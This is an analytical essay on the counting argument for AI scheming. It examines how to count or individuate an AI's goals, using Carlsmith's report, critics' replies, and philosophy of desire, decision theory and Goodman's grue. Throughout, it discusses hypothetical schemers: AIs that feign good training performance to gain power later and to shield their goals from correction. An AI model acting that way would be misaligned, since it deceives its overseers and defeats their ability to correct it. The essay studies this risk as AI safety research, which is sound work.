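# When Are Two AI Goals Distinct? Individuating Goals in Order to Count Them

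## Why an argument about scheming needs a way to count goals

A counting argument infers how likely an outcome is from how many ways it can come about. Most lottery tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use such arguments to predict what a trained AI will want. The best-known one concerns scheming. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training so that it can later gain power and use it to pursue some long-term goal of its own. According to this argument, a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it perform well without an ulterior motive, so training will probably produce a schemer.

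Unlike lottery tickets, goals don't come with printed numbers that tell them apart. If one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make paperclips every day except Tuesday, they might have two goals or two versions of one goal. A count of their goals can't be right or wrong until someone specifies which.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith gave the argument the form that later writers have attacked and defended. He credits earlier versions to the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu.

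### Training, episodes and four kinds of model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model acts, its actions receive a score called the reward, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. After enough repetitions, the model is good at whatever earns reward. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, so if the finished model has a goal, meaning something it aims at for its own sake, that goal arose as a by-product of these shifts, and the developers can only infer what it is.

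Training responds to the results of an action only within some stretch of time, which Carlsmith calls the episode. A training run that starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July cannot have an episode longer than six months, since nothing that happens in August can affect an update made in June. The episode may be far shorter, and need not match what engineers call an "episode", such as a single game of chess. As Carlsmith explains in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the episode limits what training directly pressures a model to care about, but not what the model ends up caring about. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could still come to want as many gold coins as possible over all time. If collecting coins now never reduces the number it can collect later, its ten-minute scores would not distinguish it from a model that wanted only the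 coins it could collect in those ten minutes.

Suppose, then, that a model trained on gold coins earns very high reward. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would do so:

- A training saint wants exactly what training rewards, which here is gold coins on the episode.
- A misgeneralised non-training-gamer wants something that happened to go along with the coins. Perhaps coins were the only gold objects around, and the model came to want gold things in general. Put an easy gold cupcake in front of it and it will go for the cupcake, and lose reward.
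- A reward-on-the-episode seeker understands that it is in training and wants the reward itself, like an employee who simply enjoys good performance reviews.
- A schemer also understands that it is in training, but its goal reaches beyond the episode. It pursues reward because it expects high reward to bring power later, either to itself or to other AIs.

The most common explanation for why high reward would bring a schemer power is self-protection. If a model scores badly, gradient descent changes its weights, and its goal may change with them. If it scores well, its goal may survive until the model can act on it freely.

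The four kinds of model can look the same from the outside throughout training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on predicting AI motives, points out that identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Good scores therefore don't show which kind of model training has produced, and the counting argument is an attempt to say something about that in advance.

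### The argument, premise by premise

In outline, Carlsmith argues as follows:

1. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with any of a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode.
3. So there are "more" schemers that perform well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

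The gold coins example illustrates the claim that non-schemers need specific goals. The training saint has to want gold coins on the episode, and the reward seeker has to want reward on the episode. The misgeneralised model's goal can vary somewhat, but it has to track coin-collecting very closely, or the model's scores would drop. Carlsmith's examples of schemers' goals are paperclips over all time, staples over all time and happiness over all time. These goals are entirely different, but a model with any of them would score well for now and wait. Many different goals can therefore lead to scheming, because which one the schemer has makes no difference to how it behaves in training.

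That holds only if scheming is a good strategy, a condition that Carlsmith states and regards as uncertain. Gradient descent might keep changing a model's goal no matter how well the model scores, or the prospect of power might be too remote to be worth the wait. In either case, many long-range goals would give a model no reason to scheme, and the wide range of goals that lead to scheming would shrink. Even if we grant the condition, we still have to decide how to count goals.

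Carlsmith's argument takes some selection into account. It excludes every model that performs badly, then compares the numbers of schemers and non-schemers among the rest. This makes it harder to dismiss than the cruder argument that an AI will probably have a bad goal because most possible goals are bad. The cruder reasoning would also imply that nobody could build a car, because most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

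Carlsmith concludes that this comparison underlies most of the other arguments for expecting schemers. In one, training produces a long-range goal by accident. In another, a model has just come to understand its situation but its goal does not yet earn full reward, and the smallest change that would fix this may well turn it into a schemer. In a third, gradient descent prefers simple goals, and schemers can have simpler ones because they have more goals to choose from. Each argument relies for its plausibility on the large number of schemer-like goals. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) still use the idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They sort the motives that training could favour into three groups: schemers, "fitness-seekers" (which want reward or something close to it) and patchworks of narrower motives. They write that there are "vastly more schemers than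 fitness-seekers", but qualify this with "in some sense" and cite Carlsmith to explain the sense.

### From "more" to "more likely"

Carlsmith uses the term "strict counting argument" for the direct step from "more possible schemers perform well" to "training probably selects a schemer". He does not rest his case on this step, because he is not sure how to make sense of it.

On its most natural reading, the step assumes that every model that performs well is equally likely to be the one gradient descent finds, and that most of these models are schemers. Carlsmith doubts that this is a good approximation. The kinds of model differ in ways that might affect which one gradient descent finds. For example, schemers have to do strategic reasoning that the others don't need.

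On a more cautious reading, training may favour some models over others, but nobody knows which, so one should treat them all as equally likely to be favoured. Most of the probability then goes to schemers again. This appeals to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known that favours one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its name in 1921. It was previously called the "principle of non-sufficient reason", as the philosopher of science John Norton recounts in *Problems for Probability*. Right after stating the rule, Keynes warned that in that form it can lead to contradictions, typically when the same possibilities are divided up in different ways.

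The strict argument uses the principle only once, to get from the claim that there are more schemers to the conclusion that one should expect a schemer. Everything before that step could be true even if training produced only saints.

Even an astronomical majority of schemer-like goals settles little unless training is close to neutral between schemers and non-schemers. Carlsmith illustrates this with a toy calculation that assumes 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If one step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps' worth of pressure against schemers is enough to cancel that majority, and training a very large model may well involve more than a million steps. Carlsmith says he made up the ratio. He could hardly have estimated it without knowing which goals to count separately.

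The argument that persuades him is looser, and he calls it the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training won't select one. The number of goals is then a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't fix the probability. He gives no comparable weight to the possibility that a model seeks reward because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, since that takes one peculiar goal. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether it persuades him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. His overall estimate, which he says comes from his gut, is about 25% that a somewhat-better-than-human model trained by standard methods would be scheming, given that it coherently pursues goals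 and understands its own situation.

Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope, two AI researchers, reject both versions. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. (Carlsmith's estimate is conditional and theirs is not, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.) They build a parallel argument that wrongly predicts that neural networks will merely memorise their training data. They also object that the hazy version still applies indifference, but to an ill-defined set of "ways" for training to go. The charge of indifference seems a little too strong, since Carlsmith's hazy version requires substantial weight on scheming, not equal weights. The charge that the set is ill-defined is harder to answer, because "lots of ways" is still a count, if a rough one. Someone who treated all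 goals that reach beyond the episode as a single goal would count only one way to be a schemer, and that count would give them no reason to expect scheming.

### What is there to count?

The premises are about goals, the comparison of "more schemers" is about individual models, and the conclusion is about a class of model. Counting these different things can give very different answers.

One goal can belong to many models, because models that want the same thing can differ in what they know and how they reason. In an invented example, a thousand schemer-like goals each occur in ten possible settings of the weights, and a single non-schemer goal occurs in a million. There are then a thousand times as many schemer-like goals, but non-schemer models outnumber schemers by a hundred to one. A majority of goals becomes a majority of models only if no goal takes up vastly more settings than the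 rest. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, compares this problem to drawing a map. Describing complicated minds by their goals alone may distort their proportions as badly as a Mercator projection, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

Counting classes of model rather than individual goals gives a different answer. If there are four classes and we have no idea which one training favours, dividing probability equally among them gives a one in four chance of a schemer. Dividing it equally among goals, at Carlsmith's toy ratio, makes a schemer almost certain. Carlsmith is somewhat drawn to counting classes, much as someone guessing where a stranger will eat, without knowing what cuisine he likes, might divide probability equally among cuisines rather than restaurants.

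In a footnote to the comparison, Carlsmith concedes that the space of possible goals "isn't very well-defined". He adds that it seems to be infinite in the abstract, so comparing sets of goals requires a measure, which assigns each set a size, rather than a plain count. Length is a familiar measure. One line can be twice as long as another, for example, even though both contain infinitely many points. Carlsmith uses "count" loosely to mean something like a measure. He also points out that a network's weights have only finitely many possible settings on a real computer, so a literal count is possible.

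It is available at least for settings of the weights. To turn it into a count of goals, or even of schemers and non-schemers, we have to say which goal, if any, each setting has. A coarse sorting might be enough to separate schemers from non-schemers. But the claim that one side has a wide variety of goals and the other only a few requires a finer sorting, with a rule for when two settings have the same goal.

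### Are there goals in there at all?

Whether such a sorting has a right answer depends partly on what goals are. Belrose and Pope contrast two views. According to goal realism, goals are real causes inside an AI and the fundamental explanation of its behaviour. According to goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope favour, talk of goals is only a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, the AI has learned a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and people may ascribe a goal to it if they find that a convenient summary.

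Belrose and Pope bring this up because of the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal for rescuing the principle of indifference from its contradictions. Huemer holds that when one variable explains another, indifference may be applied directly only to the explanatory variable. If goal realism is true, goals explain behaviour, so there is a case for spreading probability evenly over them. Goal reductionism treats goals as what needs explaining, so Huemer's rule forbids this. Belrose and Pope don't accept his proposal, and they reject indifference reasoning in any case. But they suspect that many people who worry about scheming tacitly hold a similar view, especially those who picture an AI with a separate "slot" for its goal.

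The dispute also matters for a reason unrelated to Huemer. If goals are inner causes, the number of different goals an AI could have might be a fact about AIs that we could discover, like the number of chemical elements. If goals are only a scheme for classifying behaviour, the number may depend on the scheme, and two people with equally useful schemes could reach different totals without either being wrong.

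Either way, anyone who wants to use the count has to say what is being counted, and Carlsmith's own example shows why this is difficult. If coins are the only gold things in training, models that want gold coins, round gold things, or gold things of any shape will all collect the same objects and earn the same reward. These could be three non-schemer goals or one goal described in three ways. Among schemers, wanting paperclips over all time might or might not be a different goal from wanting them for the next billion years. If a rule split the goals on both sides equally finely, the ratio of schemer to non-schemer goals would stay the same, but nothing guarantees that it will. Even a commenter who defended counting in reply to *Counting arguments in AI safety* doubted that there is a fully canonical way to lay out the space of possible AI goals, while insisting that some ways are better than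 others. Judging which are better requires first knowing what makes two goals distinct.

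## Five criteria for when two goals are the same

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege concludes that a statement of number is about a concept. "There are 52 cards here", for example, gives the number of things that fall under the concept *card*. Frege's example is a pile of playing cards, which is both one full pack and 52 cards. Someone who is handed the pile and asked only "How many?" can't answer until they are told what to count, such as cards or packs, whereas someone who is handed a stone can find its weight without being told anything more (translation excerpted by Brandom in *Passages from Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik by G. Frege*).

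Not every concept supports counting. Frege observes that we can divide a red thing in many ways and the parts are still red, so no finite number belongs to the concept *red*. The concept *goal* seems similar. Adding a condition to the goal of making paperclips gives another goal, such as making steel paperclips or making steel paperclips before noon. Frege also holds that a symbol can stand for an object only if we have a test that settles, for anything else we might name, whether it is that same object, though we may not always be able to carry the test out. Philosophers call a word like "card" a sortal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sortal gives us a way to count things of a kind, which requires knowing which of them are the same and which are different.

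The question "How many goals would lead an AI to scheme?" has no answer until someone defines "same goal", though with a definition the answer might be objective. Frege points out that the North Sea is objective even though people chose which stretch of water to call by that name. Several definitions of "same goal" are plausible, however.

### Five definitions of "same goal"

- Description: two goals are the same if and only if the same sentence, in some fixed language, states both.
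- Content: two goals are the same if and only if exactly the same possible worlds would satisfy them. A possible world is a complete way for things to go, past and future included. The content of "own at least one coin" is the set of all worlds in which the agent owns at least one coin.
- Ranking: two goals are the same if and only if they put all outcomes in the same order. Whenever one goal makes outcome A better than B, worse than B or just as good, so does the other.
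- Behaviour: two goals are the same over a stated range of situations if and only if agents with those goals, and with the same beliefs and abilities, would act alike in every situation in the range.
- Inner state: two goals are the same if and only if the same kind of internal state, such as a pattern of activity in a neural network, does the work of a goal in the AIs that have them.

Each definition sorts goals into groups that don't overlap, and the number of goals is the number of groups. A looser rule, such as "the goals are similar enough", would not do this. Wanting 100 coins is very similar to wanting 101, which is very similar to wanting 102, and so on up to a million. Either all of these count as one goal, or the rule doesn't sort them into separate groups.

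People who talk about an AI's goals rarely say which definition they are using. Carlsmith's list of schemers' goals (paperclips, staples, happiness) suggests counting goals by description, or perhaps by content. A goal reductionist, who thinks goals are only patterns in behaviour, would presumably count them by behaviour, while a goal realist has some reason to count inner states.

The definitions don't fall into a neat order from fine to coarse, in which description makes the most distinctions and behaviour the fewest. Goals stated in the same words usually have the same content, but not when the words refer to whoever is using them. If two copies of an AI each want "that I keep running", the same sentence states both goals, but a world in which only one copy survives satisfies only that copy's goal.

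The content and ranking criteria agree about goals that are either met or not met, except trivial ones that every world satisfies or none does. A nontrivial goal of this kind ranks all the worlds that satisfy it above all the worlds that don't, so the set of satisfying worlds and the ranking can each be worked out from the other. But many of the goals in arguments about scheming are a matter of degree. If an AI wants as many gold coins as possible, a thousand coins are better than a hundred and worse than a million, and no number is enough. Such goals have no set of satisfying worlds to compare unless someone picks a threshold, but they can still be compared by their rankings.

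Some economists define ranking and behaviour so that they nearly coincide. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition common in economics books, on which a person prefers A to B if they would choose A given the choice. He adds that the definition needs repair, because a person who is indifferent between two options still picks one of them, and that shouldn't count as preferring it. Similarly, two AIs might rank red and blue coins equally, while one always picks up the red coins first and the other the blue, so that they have the same goal by ranking but different goals by behaviour.

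The two definitions can also give different counts when choices involve risk. Suppose two AIs both prefer more coins to fewer, but one values each coin equally and the other values a pile of coins at the square of their number. Each can take two coins for certain or a fair coin toss for three coins or none. For the first AI, the certain option is worth 2 and the toss is worth 1.5 on average, so it takes the two coins. For the second, the certain option is worth 4 and the toss 4.5 on average, so it gambles. The AIs choose differently even though they rank every number of coins in the same order. Ranking gambles as well as outcomes would capture this difference, but it would raise the count from one goal to two.

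Two goals are the same by the behavioural criterion if they lead to the same behaviour across a range of situations, so each choice of range gives a different definition. If the range covers only training, a training saint and a schemer that both earn full reward act alike and so have the same goal, leaving no distinct goals for a counting argument to compare. If the range also includes the first safe opportunity to seize power, their goals are different. Widening the range can split goals but never merge them, so anyone who counts by behaviour has to decide how wide it should be. One difficulty is whether to include situations that the AI could never reach.

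### Applying the definitions

The table applies the five definitions to five pairs of goals. The pair about winning adapts a tennis match example from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025). The two AIs in the fourth row are the ones that chose differently over the coin toss.

| Pair of goals | Description | Content | Ranking | Behaviour | Inner state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
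| "Own twelve coins" and "own a dozen coins" | Different | Same | Same | Same in every situation | Open |
| "Coins" and "gold discs used as money" | Different | Different | Different | Same while every coin is gold | Open |
| "Win" and "win within ten minutes" | Different | Different | Different | Same if every game ends within ten minutes | Open |
| More coins, valued equally, and more coins, valued by the square of their number | Different | No verdict | Same | Same until a gamble comes up | Open |
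| "That I keep running", in each of two identical copies | Same | Different | Different | Same until only one copy can keep running | Same |

The verdicts on "coins" and "gold discs used as money" assume that "coin" has its ordinary meaning, which includes copper coins. An AI that has only encountered gold coins might not have that concept, and we can't tell from the phrases whether it does. If by "coin" it means a gold disc used as money, the two phrases have the same content for that AI, and the second row should match the first.

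Any outcome that satisfies the goal of winning within ten minutes also satisfies the goal of winning. But an AI that only wants to win is indifferent between winning in nine minutes and winning in fifteen, while one that wants to win within ten has a reason to hurry. If the game is already in its twelfth minute, the AI that wanted a quick win can no longer achieve its goal, so it may do anything, and it might still win.

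Most of the inner-state column is open because filling it in would require looking inside the AI, not just at words. Even then, the count could be higher than expected. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different systems can implement the same goal in radically different ways, and the same might be true of different parts of one system.

### This cheese, any cheese, or cheese now?

Rajcic and Søgaard come to the problem of distinguishing goals through a different question, whether researchers can measure how goal-directed a system is. One proposal, from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, is that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour well. The standard example is a mouse in a grid. The assumption that the mouse wants cheese predicts its moves well if it keeps turning towards the cheese, but badly if it wanders at random.

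It is unclear which goal the mouse has. It might want this particular piece of cheese, or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, or be content to claim it now and eat it later. It might want only some ingredient of the cheese, or an end to its hunger. The general problem, which Rajcic and Søgaard call the problem of granularity, is to distinguish being directed at a goal that a list of propositions describes from being directed at a goal that the same list plus one more describes. They add a related difficulty about swapping one proposition for another. If the goal is to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether buffalo cheese counts, or whether a legal right to the cheese would be enough.

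Many of these questions have answers. If we swap the piece of cheese for another and the mouse chases the new one just as eagerly, it didn't care about that particular piece. (This assumes that the mouse noticed the swap, which is why the behaviour definition has to hold beliefs fixed.) Delaying the meal, or separating the cheese from its proteins, can rule out other possibilities. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a measurement only shows how well a model fits the system it describes. They have other arguments for this, but the questions about cheese aren't enough to establish it, because nearly all of them can be tested by experiment.

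These questions have no natural stopping point, because after any finite number of experiments, someone can propose another condition that the experiments didn't test. Some conditions also can't be tested in the environment at hand. In a grid with no cheese, no route is better than any other for a cheese-seeker, so wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, as Rajcic and Søgaard note.

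The number of questions we use to distinguish goals can change the result of a counting argument. Suppose we use ten independent yes-or-no questions, so that each broad goal divides into 2^10, or 1,024, finer goals. An AI that wants gold coins on the episode for their own sake loses reward if its goal excludes coins that turn up in training. Say that training penalises one of the two answers to six of the ten questions. Then only 2^4, or 16, versions of the goal still earn full reward. A schemer that wants paperclips in the distant future will collect the coins whatever sort of paperclip it has in mind, so nearly all of its 1,024 versions earn full reward. The exceptions are goals such as wanting paperclips "but only today", which give the AI no reason to scheme. The extra detail multiplies the ratio of schemer to non-schemer goals by about 64, even though the training is the same.

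A defender of the counting argument could fairly reply that the asymmetry is real, since training does constrain the goals of non-schemers more tightly, and that this was the argument's point. But the size of the asymmetry depends on the number of questions. If there were twenty questions and training penalised one answer to twelve of them, the factor would be 4,096.

### Goals and the words for them

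People leave out detail when they report their own goals, too. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara argued in "Specifying Desires" (2013) that true desire reports often don't fully specify what would satisfy the desire. "Fiona wants to catch a fish" can be true even though a poisoned minnow wouldn't satisfy her. She wants a fish that is edible and large enough for a meal, but nobody says so.

Fara's argument relies on intuitions about when people have got what they want, and other philosophers don't share them. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, reach a similar conclusion from what people are disposed to do. Their target is the common view that if someone wants something to be true, they have a desire that is satisfied in exactly the possible worlds where it is true. Their character Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie. She says that she wants to drink some milk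 but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Millie had a desire that was satisfied in exactly the worlds where she drinks milk, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would lead to her drinking milk.
2. She isn't disposed to do that, since she won't touch the only milk she believes she can get.
3. So she has no desire that is satisfied in exactly those worlds.
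4. But she does want to drink milk.
5. So wanting to drink milk doesn't require a desire that is satisfied whenever one drinks milk.

The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because Millie may be speaking loosely when she says she wants milk, and strictly she may want only fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who says at a party in London that she lives in Paris, though she lives just outside the city limits. Brigitte has to take this back if someone presses her. But if someone points out to Millie that what she wants is fresh milk, she doesn't have to admit that she never wanted milk. She is more like Yannick, who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and truthfully says that he lives in Paris.

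One could also resist the fourth step by using the philosopher David Braun's distinction between what a speaker says and what they assert, which allows someone to say something false while asserting something true. A teacher who tells a seminar "I want everyone to arrive on time" may, strictly, be saying something false about every human being while asserting something true about the students in the room. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer that the teacher would back down if pressed, whereas Millie wouldn't. But how people respond to being corrected seems weak evidence about what they want. This disagreement hardly matters for counting goals, because whether Millie's report is true but incomplete or strictly false, it doesn't pick out exactly the worlds that would satisfy her.

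Counting descriptions can therefore overcount or undercount goals. "Millie wants milk" and "Millie wants fresh milk" may describe the same desire, which would then be counted twice. "Wants milk" may also be true of both Millie and someone who would happily drink it spoiled, in which case two different goals would be counted as one. "Paperclips over all time" is similarly unspecific. It doesn't settle whether a paperclip has to be able to hold paper, or whether one enormous paperclip is better than a thousand ordinary ones, but an AI with that goal would have to act one way or another when the difference came up. Carlsmith's three examples might therefore stand for three goals or for three large families of goals.

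Comparing goals by content avoids the problem with words, but it requires a set of possible worlds, just as comparing them by ranking requires a set of outcomes. In both cases, someone has to decide how finely to divide those worlds or outcomes.

### Broome's rule for dividing up outcomes

The philosopher John Broome faced a version of this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) recounts his example of a man called Maurice. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him. But between mountaineering and staying at home he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, which decision theorists usually treat as clearly irrational,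 yet Maurice seems reasonable.

The usual solution is to divide the outcomes more finely. Staying at home after turning down a mountaineering trip, which Maurice considers cowardly, is treated as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. His preferences are then no longer circular, because he ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with cowardice.

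But the same trick removes any circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They can say that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different outcomes, and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. If people can always do this, the rule against circular preferences forbids nothing. Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only when they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. If one way of coming to be at home is cowardly, Maurice has a reason to care which way it happened, but the mere fact that C was on offer gives no such reason. Broome also proposed a version that counts outcomes without such a difference as distinct but requires the agent to be indifferent between them, and he considered the two versions roughly equivalent.

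Broome used the problem against the moderate Humean view of rationality. A Humean (after David Hume) believes that no preference is irrational on its own, and a moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) argues that the moderate position collapses, because the ban on circular preferences is empty unless one says that certain individual preferences are irrational, which a Humean denies.

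Broome's rule is about outcomes, so it would affect a count of goals only indirectly. It would determine which outcomes there are to rank, and two goals would be the same if they ranked those outcomes in the same order. Its attraction is that it would stop the endless refinement. Presumably nothing makes it rational to prefer a paperclip made on Monday to an identical one made on Tuesday, so the two would count as one outcome. "Paperclips, except on Tuesdays" would then no longer count as a goal, because it would have to rank the same outcome in two places. Most goals with arbitrary exceptions would be ruled out for the same reason.

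But these goals would drop off the list because a rational agent couldn't have them, and gradient descent could still produce an AI that does. A counting argument is supposed to predict what training will produce. If an AI shuts down its paperclip factory every Tuesday because of what it ultimately wants, a theory on which it shouldn't want that is little help in predicting its behavior.

The rule might also remove more goals than either side of the debate would accept. Broome ties the rationality of a preference to goodness, so that, on Filipović's account, a fact can justify distinguishing two outcomes if it changes how good they are. If a universe full of paperclips is no better or worse than a universe full of staples, the two are the same outcome, and no goal can rank one above the other. Wanting paperclips over all time and wanting staples over all time would both disappear from the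 list, along with many of the other goals that were supposed to make schemers numerous. The count of schemers would shrink greatly, even though an AI that wanted paperclips would still compete for steel with an AI that wanted staples.

One could reply that paperclips are better *for* an AI that likes them. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome allows that people's tastes help determine what is good for them. For example, someone who finds kayaking more thrilling than climbing is better off kayaking. It is unclear whether anything can be good for an AI in this sense. If it can, wanting paperclips and wanting staples are back on the list of goals. But so is wanting paperclips made on Mondays, if an AI has a taste for them, and the rule no longer limits which goals are on the list.

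Filipović argues that every attempt to restrict the division of outcomes faces this kind of dilemma. If outcomes differ whenever the agent cares about the difference, almost any distinction is allowed. He imagines an investor called Herb, who only wants a good return but hates Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes them when the alternative is Renault. Herb's preferences are circular and look silly, but the alternative matters to him, so Fiat shares count as a different outcome in each case and his preferences are no longer circular. If we use an outside standard instead, we have to defend substantive claims about what is worth caring about. That can be hard even when the agent is a person. In one variation, Maurice would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one, and Filipović doubts that we can use Broome's rule to determine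 whether feeling silly makes this a new outcome. An AI might also not share whatever standard we choose, which makes this harder.

The philosopher James Dreier proposed testing preferences like Maurice's by asking about choices that nobody could offer, such as whether he would rather stay at home, with Rome as the only alternative, than go mountaineering. Maurice can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the only alternative. If he has the preference anyway, his divided outcomes form a genuine ranking. Filipović replies that Herb could easily have the matching preferences too. Dreier's proposal still shows how a ranking differs from behaviour, since a ranking can include comparisons that no choice could reveal.

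Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, leaves the division of outcomes to a separate theory of how to represent decisions. He argues that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already contains everything the agent cares about. If someone bets on the colour of a ball and cares only about the money, the outcomes are sums of money. If they also enjoy looking at the colour, the outcomes must include the colour too.

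This rule suits AIs better than Broome's because it doesn't hold them to a human standard of what is worth wanting. If we already know what an AI cares about, we can use the rule to decide how to describe its choices. But a counting argument starts from a list of goals that training might produce, and outcomes have to be described in enough detail to distinguish all of them. Someone who lists "paperclips, except on Tuesdays" has to record the day each paperclip was made, but someone who omits that goal has no reason to record the day, so nothing in their outcomes will show that the goal is missing.

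## Time-indexed, gerrymandered and grue-like goals

Most people would cross "paperclips, except on Tuesdays" off a list of goals as a joke. It is hard to justify doing so, because many of the obvious objections also apply to ordinary goals. The philosopher Nelson Goodman encountered the same difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the colour of emeralds as his example.

### Grue and bleen

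People have examined many emeralds and found them green, which seems a good reason to believe that all emeralds are green. Goodman picked a future time *t* and invented the word "grue". *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) defines a thing as grue if it is either examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue. Nothing has to change colour at *t*, because a grue emerald examined today is green and can stay green, while one first examined after *t* is blue.

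Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. If a thousand green emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green, they seem to support equally the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the second claim implies that the first emerald examined after *t* will be blue, which nobody believes.

Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" could define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" is the word with a date in its definition. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, points out that a ban on words that themselves refer to a time would still allow "grue", while a ban on every word that someone could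 define by referring to a time would rule out all words.

Norton thinks the symmetry between the two vocabularies proves less than it seems to. He argues that in ordinary circumstances other facts distinguish green from grue, and a good account of induction can use them. To restore the symmetry, someone would have to rewrite all of science in grue-like terms, but then the two versions may well describe the same facts in different notation. For example, physicists can add the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere without changing how any planet moves.

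Likewise, rewriting everything about an AI in terms of grue and bleen, including its beliefs, cameras and coins, may only restate an old goal in new notation. Getting a new goal requires changing what the AI is aiming at while leaving the rest of the description alone.

### Building the odd goals

Suppose that an AI has spent its whole existence collecting gold coins. Its behaviour fits the goal of collecting as many coins as possible, now and always. It also fits many others:

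- *Coins until step T, and nothing afterwards*, where T is a step that hasn't come yet. This is a time-indexed goal, because its content mentions a date or period.
- *Coins until step T, then staples.* This is a grue-like goal. It matches an ordinary goal in every case so far and departs from it later.
- *Coins, except on Tuesdays.* This is a gerrymandered goal, with an arbitrary exception. Any training run longer than a week would expose it, but "coins, except on Tuesdays after 2040" could get through.

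The number of these variants is unlimited. Suppose a goal can specify whether an AI wants coins or staples at each of the next hundred steps. There are 2^100 ways to do this, and they all agree about every past step. Only two name the same object at all hundred steps, and only 200 switch at most once. A third object or a longer future would make the number larger.

Our vocabulary makes "coins until step T, then staples" sound like two goals joined together. Suppose we define a *caple* as a coin collected before step T or a staple collected later, and a *stoin* as a staple collected before T or a coin collected later. In these terms, an AI with this goal wants one kind of thing throughout, caples, and an ordinary coin collector switches from caples to stoins at step T.

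Unlike an emerald, an AI can prepare for the change at step T. If it already cares about the staples it will collect after T, it has a reason to start building a staple warehouse before T. Its early behaviour will match the ordinary coin collector's only if preparing is impossible or not worth the effort.

The phrase "coins, then staples" could also describe an AI that cares only about coins, but whose goal will be replaced at step T. This AI has no reason to build the warehouse, and it might try to prevent the replacement. A list of goals should include "coins, then staples" for the AI that plans ahead, but the other AI adds nothing new to the list because its present goal is the ordinary one of wanting coins.

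Non-schemers can have grue-like goals too. For example, an AI might want coins on the episode if the episode takes place before 2040, and staples on the episode if it takes place later. It isn't a schemer, because it cares about nothing beyond the episode, and it earns full reward if training ends before 2040. This is a problem for the premise that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. If every odd variant counts, non-schemers also have endlessly many goals, and the proportions depend on how evenly we divide schemers' and non-schemers' goals into variants.

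### An illustration with deadlines

Even a simple family of time-indexed goals can give very different counts. Suppose an AI collects coins one step at a time, the episode ends at step 100, and time itself ends at step 10,000. Every possible goal has the form "collect as many coins as possible by step T".

If there is one goal for every step, 9,900 of the 10,000 goals (99%) reach past the episode. If we list only one goal for each power of ten, the deadlines are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and only two of the five goals (40%) reach past the episode.

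Someone who individuates goals by how they rank outcomes will say that the short list is incomplete. An AI with a deadline of step 5,000 doesn't care about a coin collected at step 5,001, but an AI with a deadline of step 5,001 does, so they rank some outcomes differently. This is a fair reason to prefer the long list, but anyone who accepts it has accepted that a single step is enough to make two goals distinct, and will find it hard to reject the caples. Someone who finds the long list absurdly fine might divide the future by orders of magnitude, much as people speak of today, this month and the next few years, but they would then have to explain why they chose powers of ten rather than powers of two.

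Training also removes some of these goals. An AI whose deadline is step 50 has no reason to collect coins after that, so it loses reward. Only AIs with deadlines at step 100 or later earn full reward, assuming as before that collecting coins now never reduces the number the AI can collect later.

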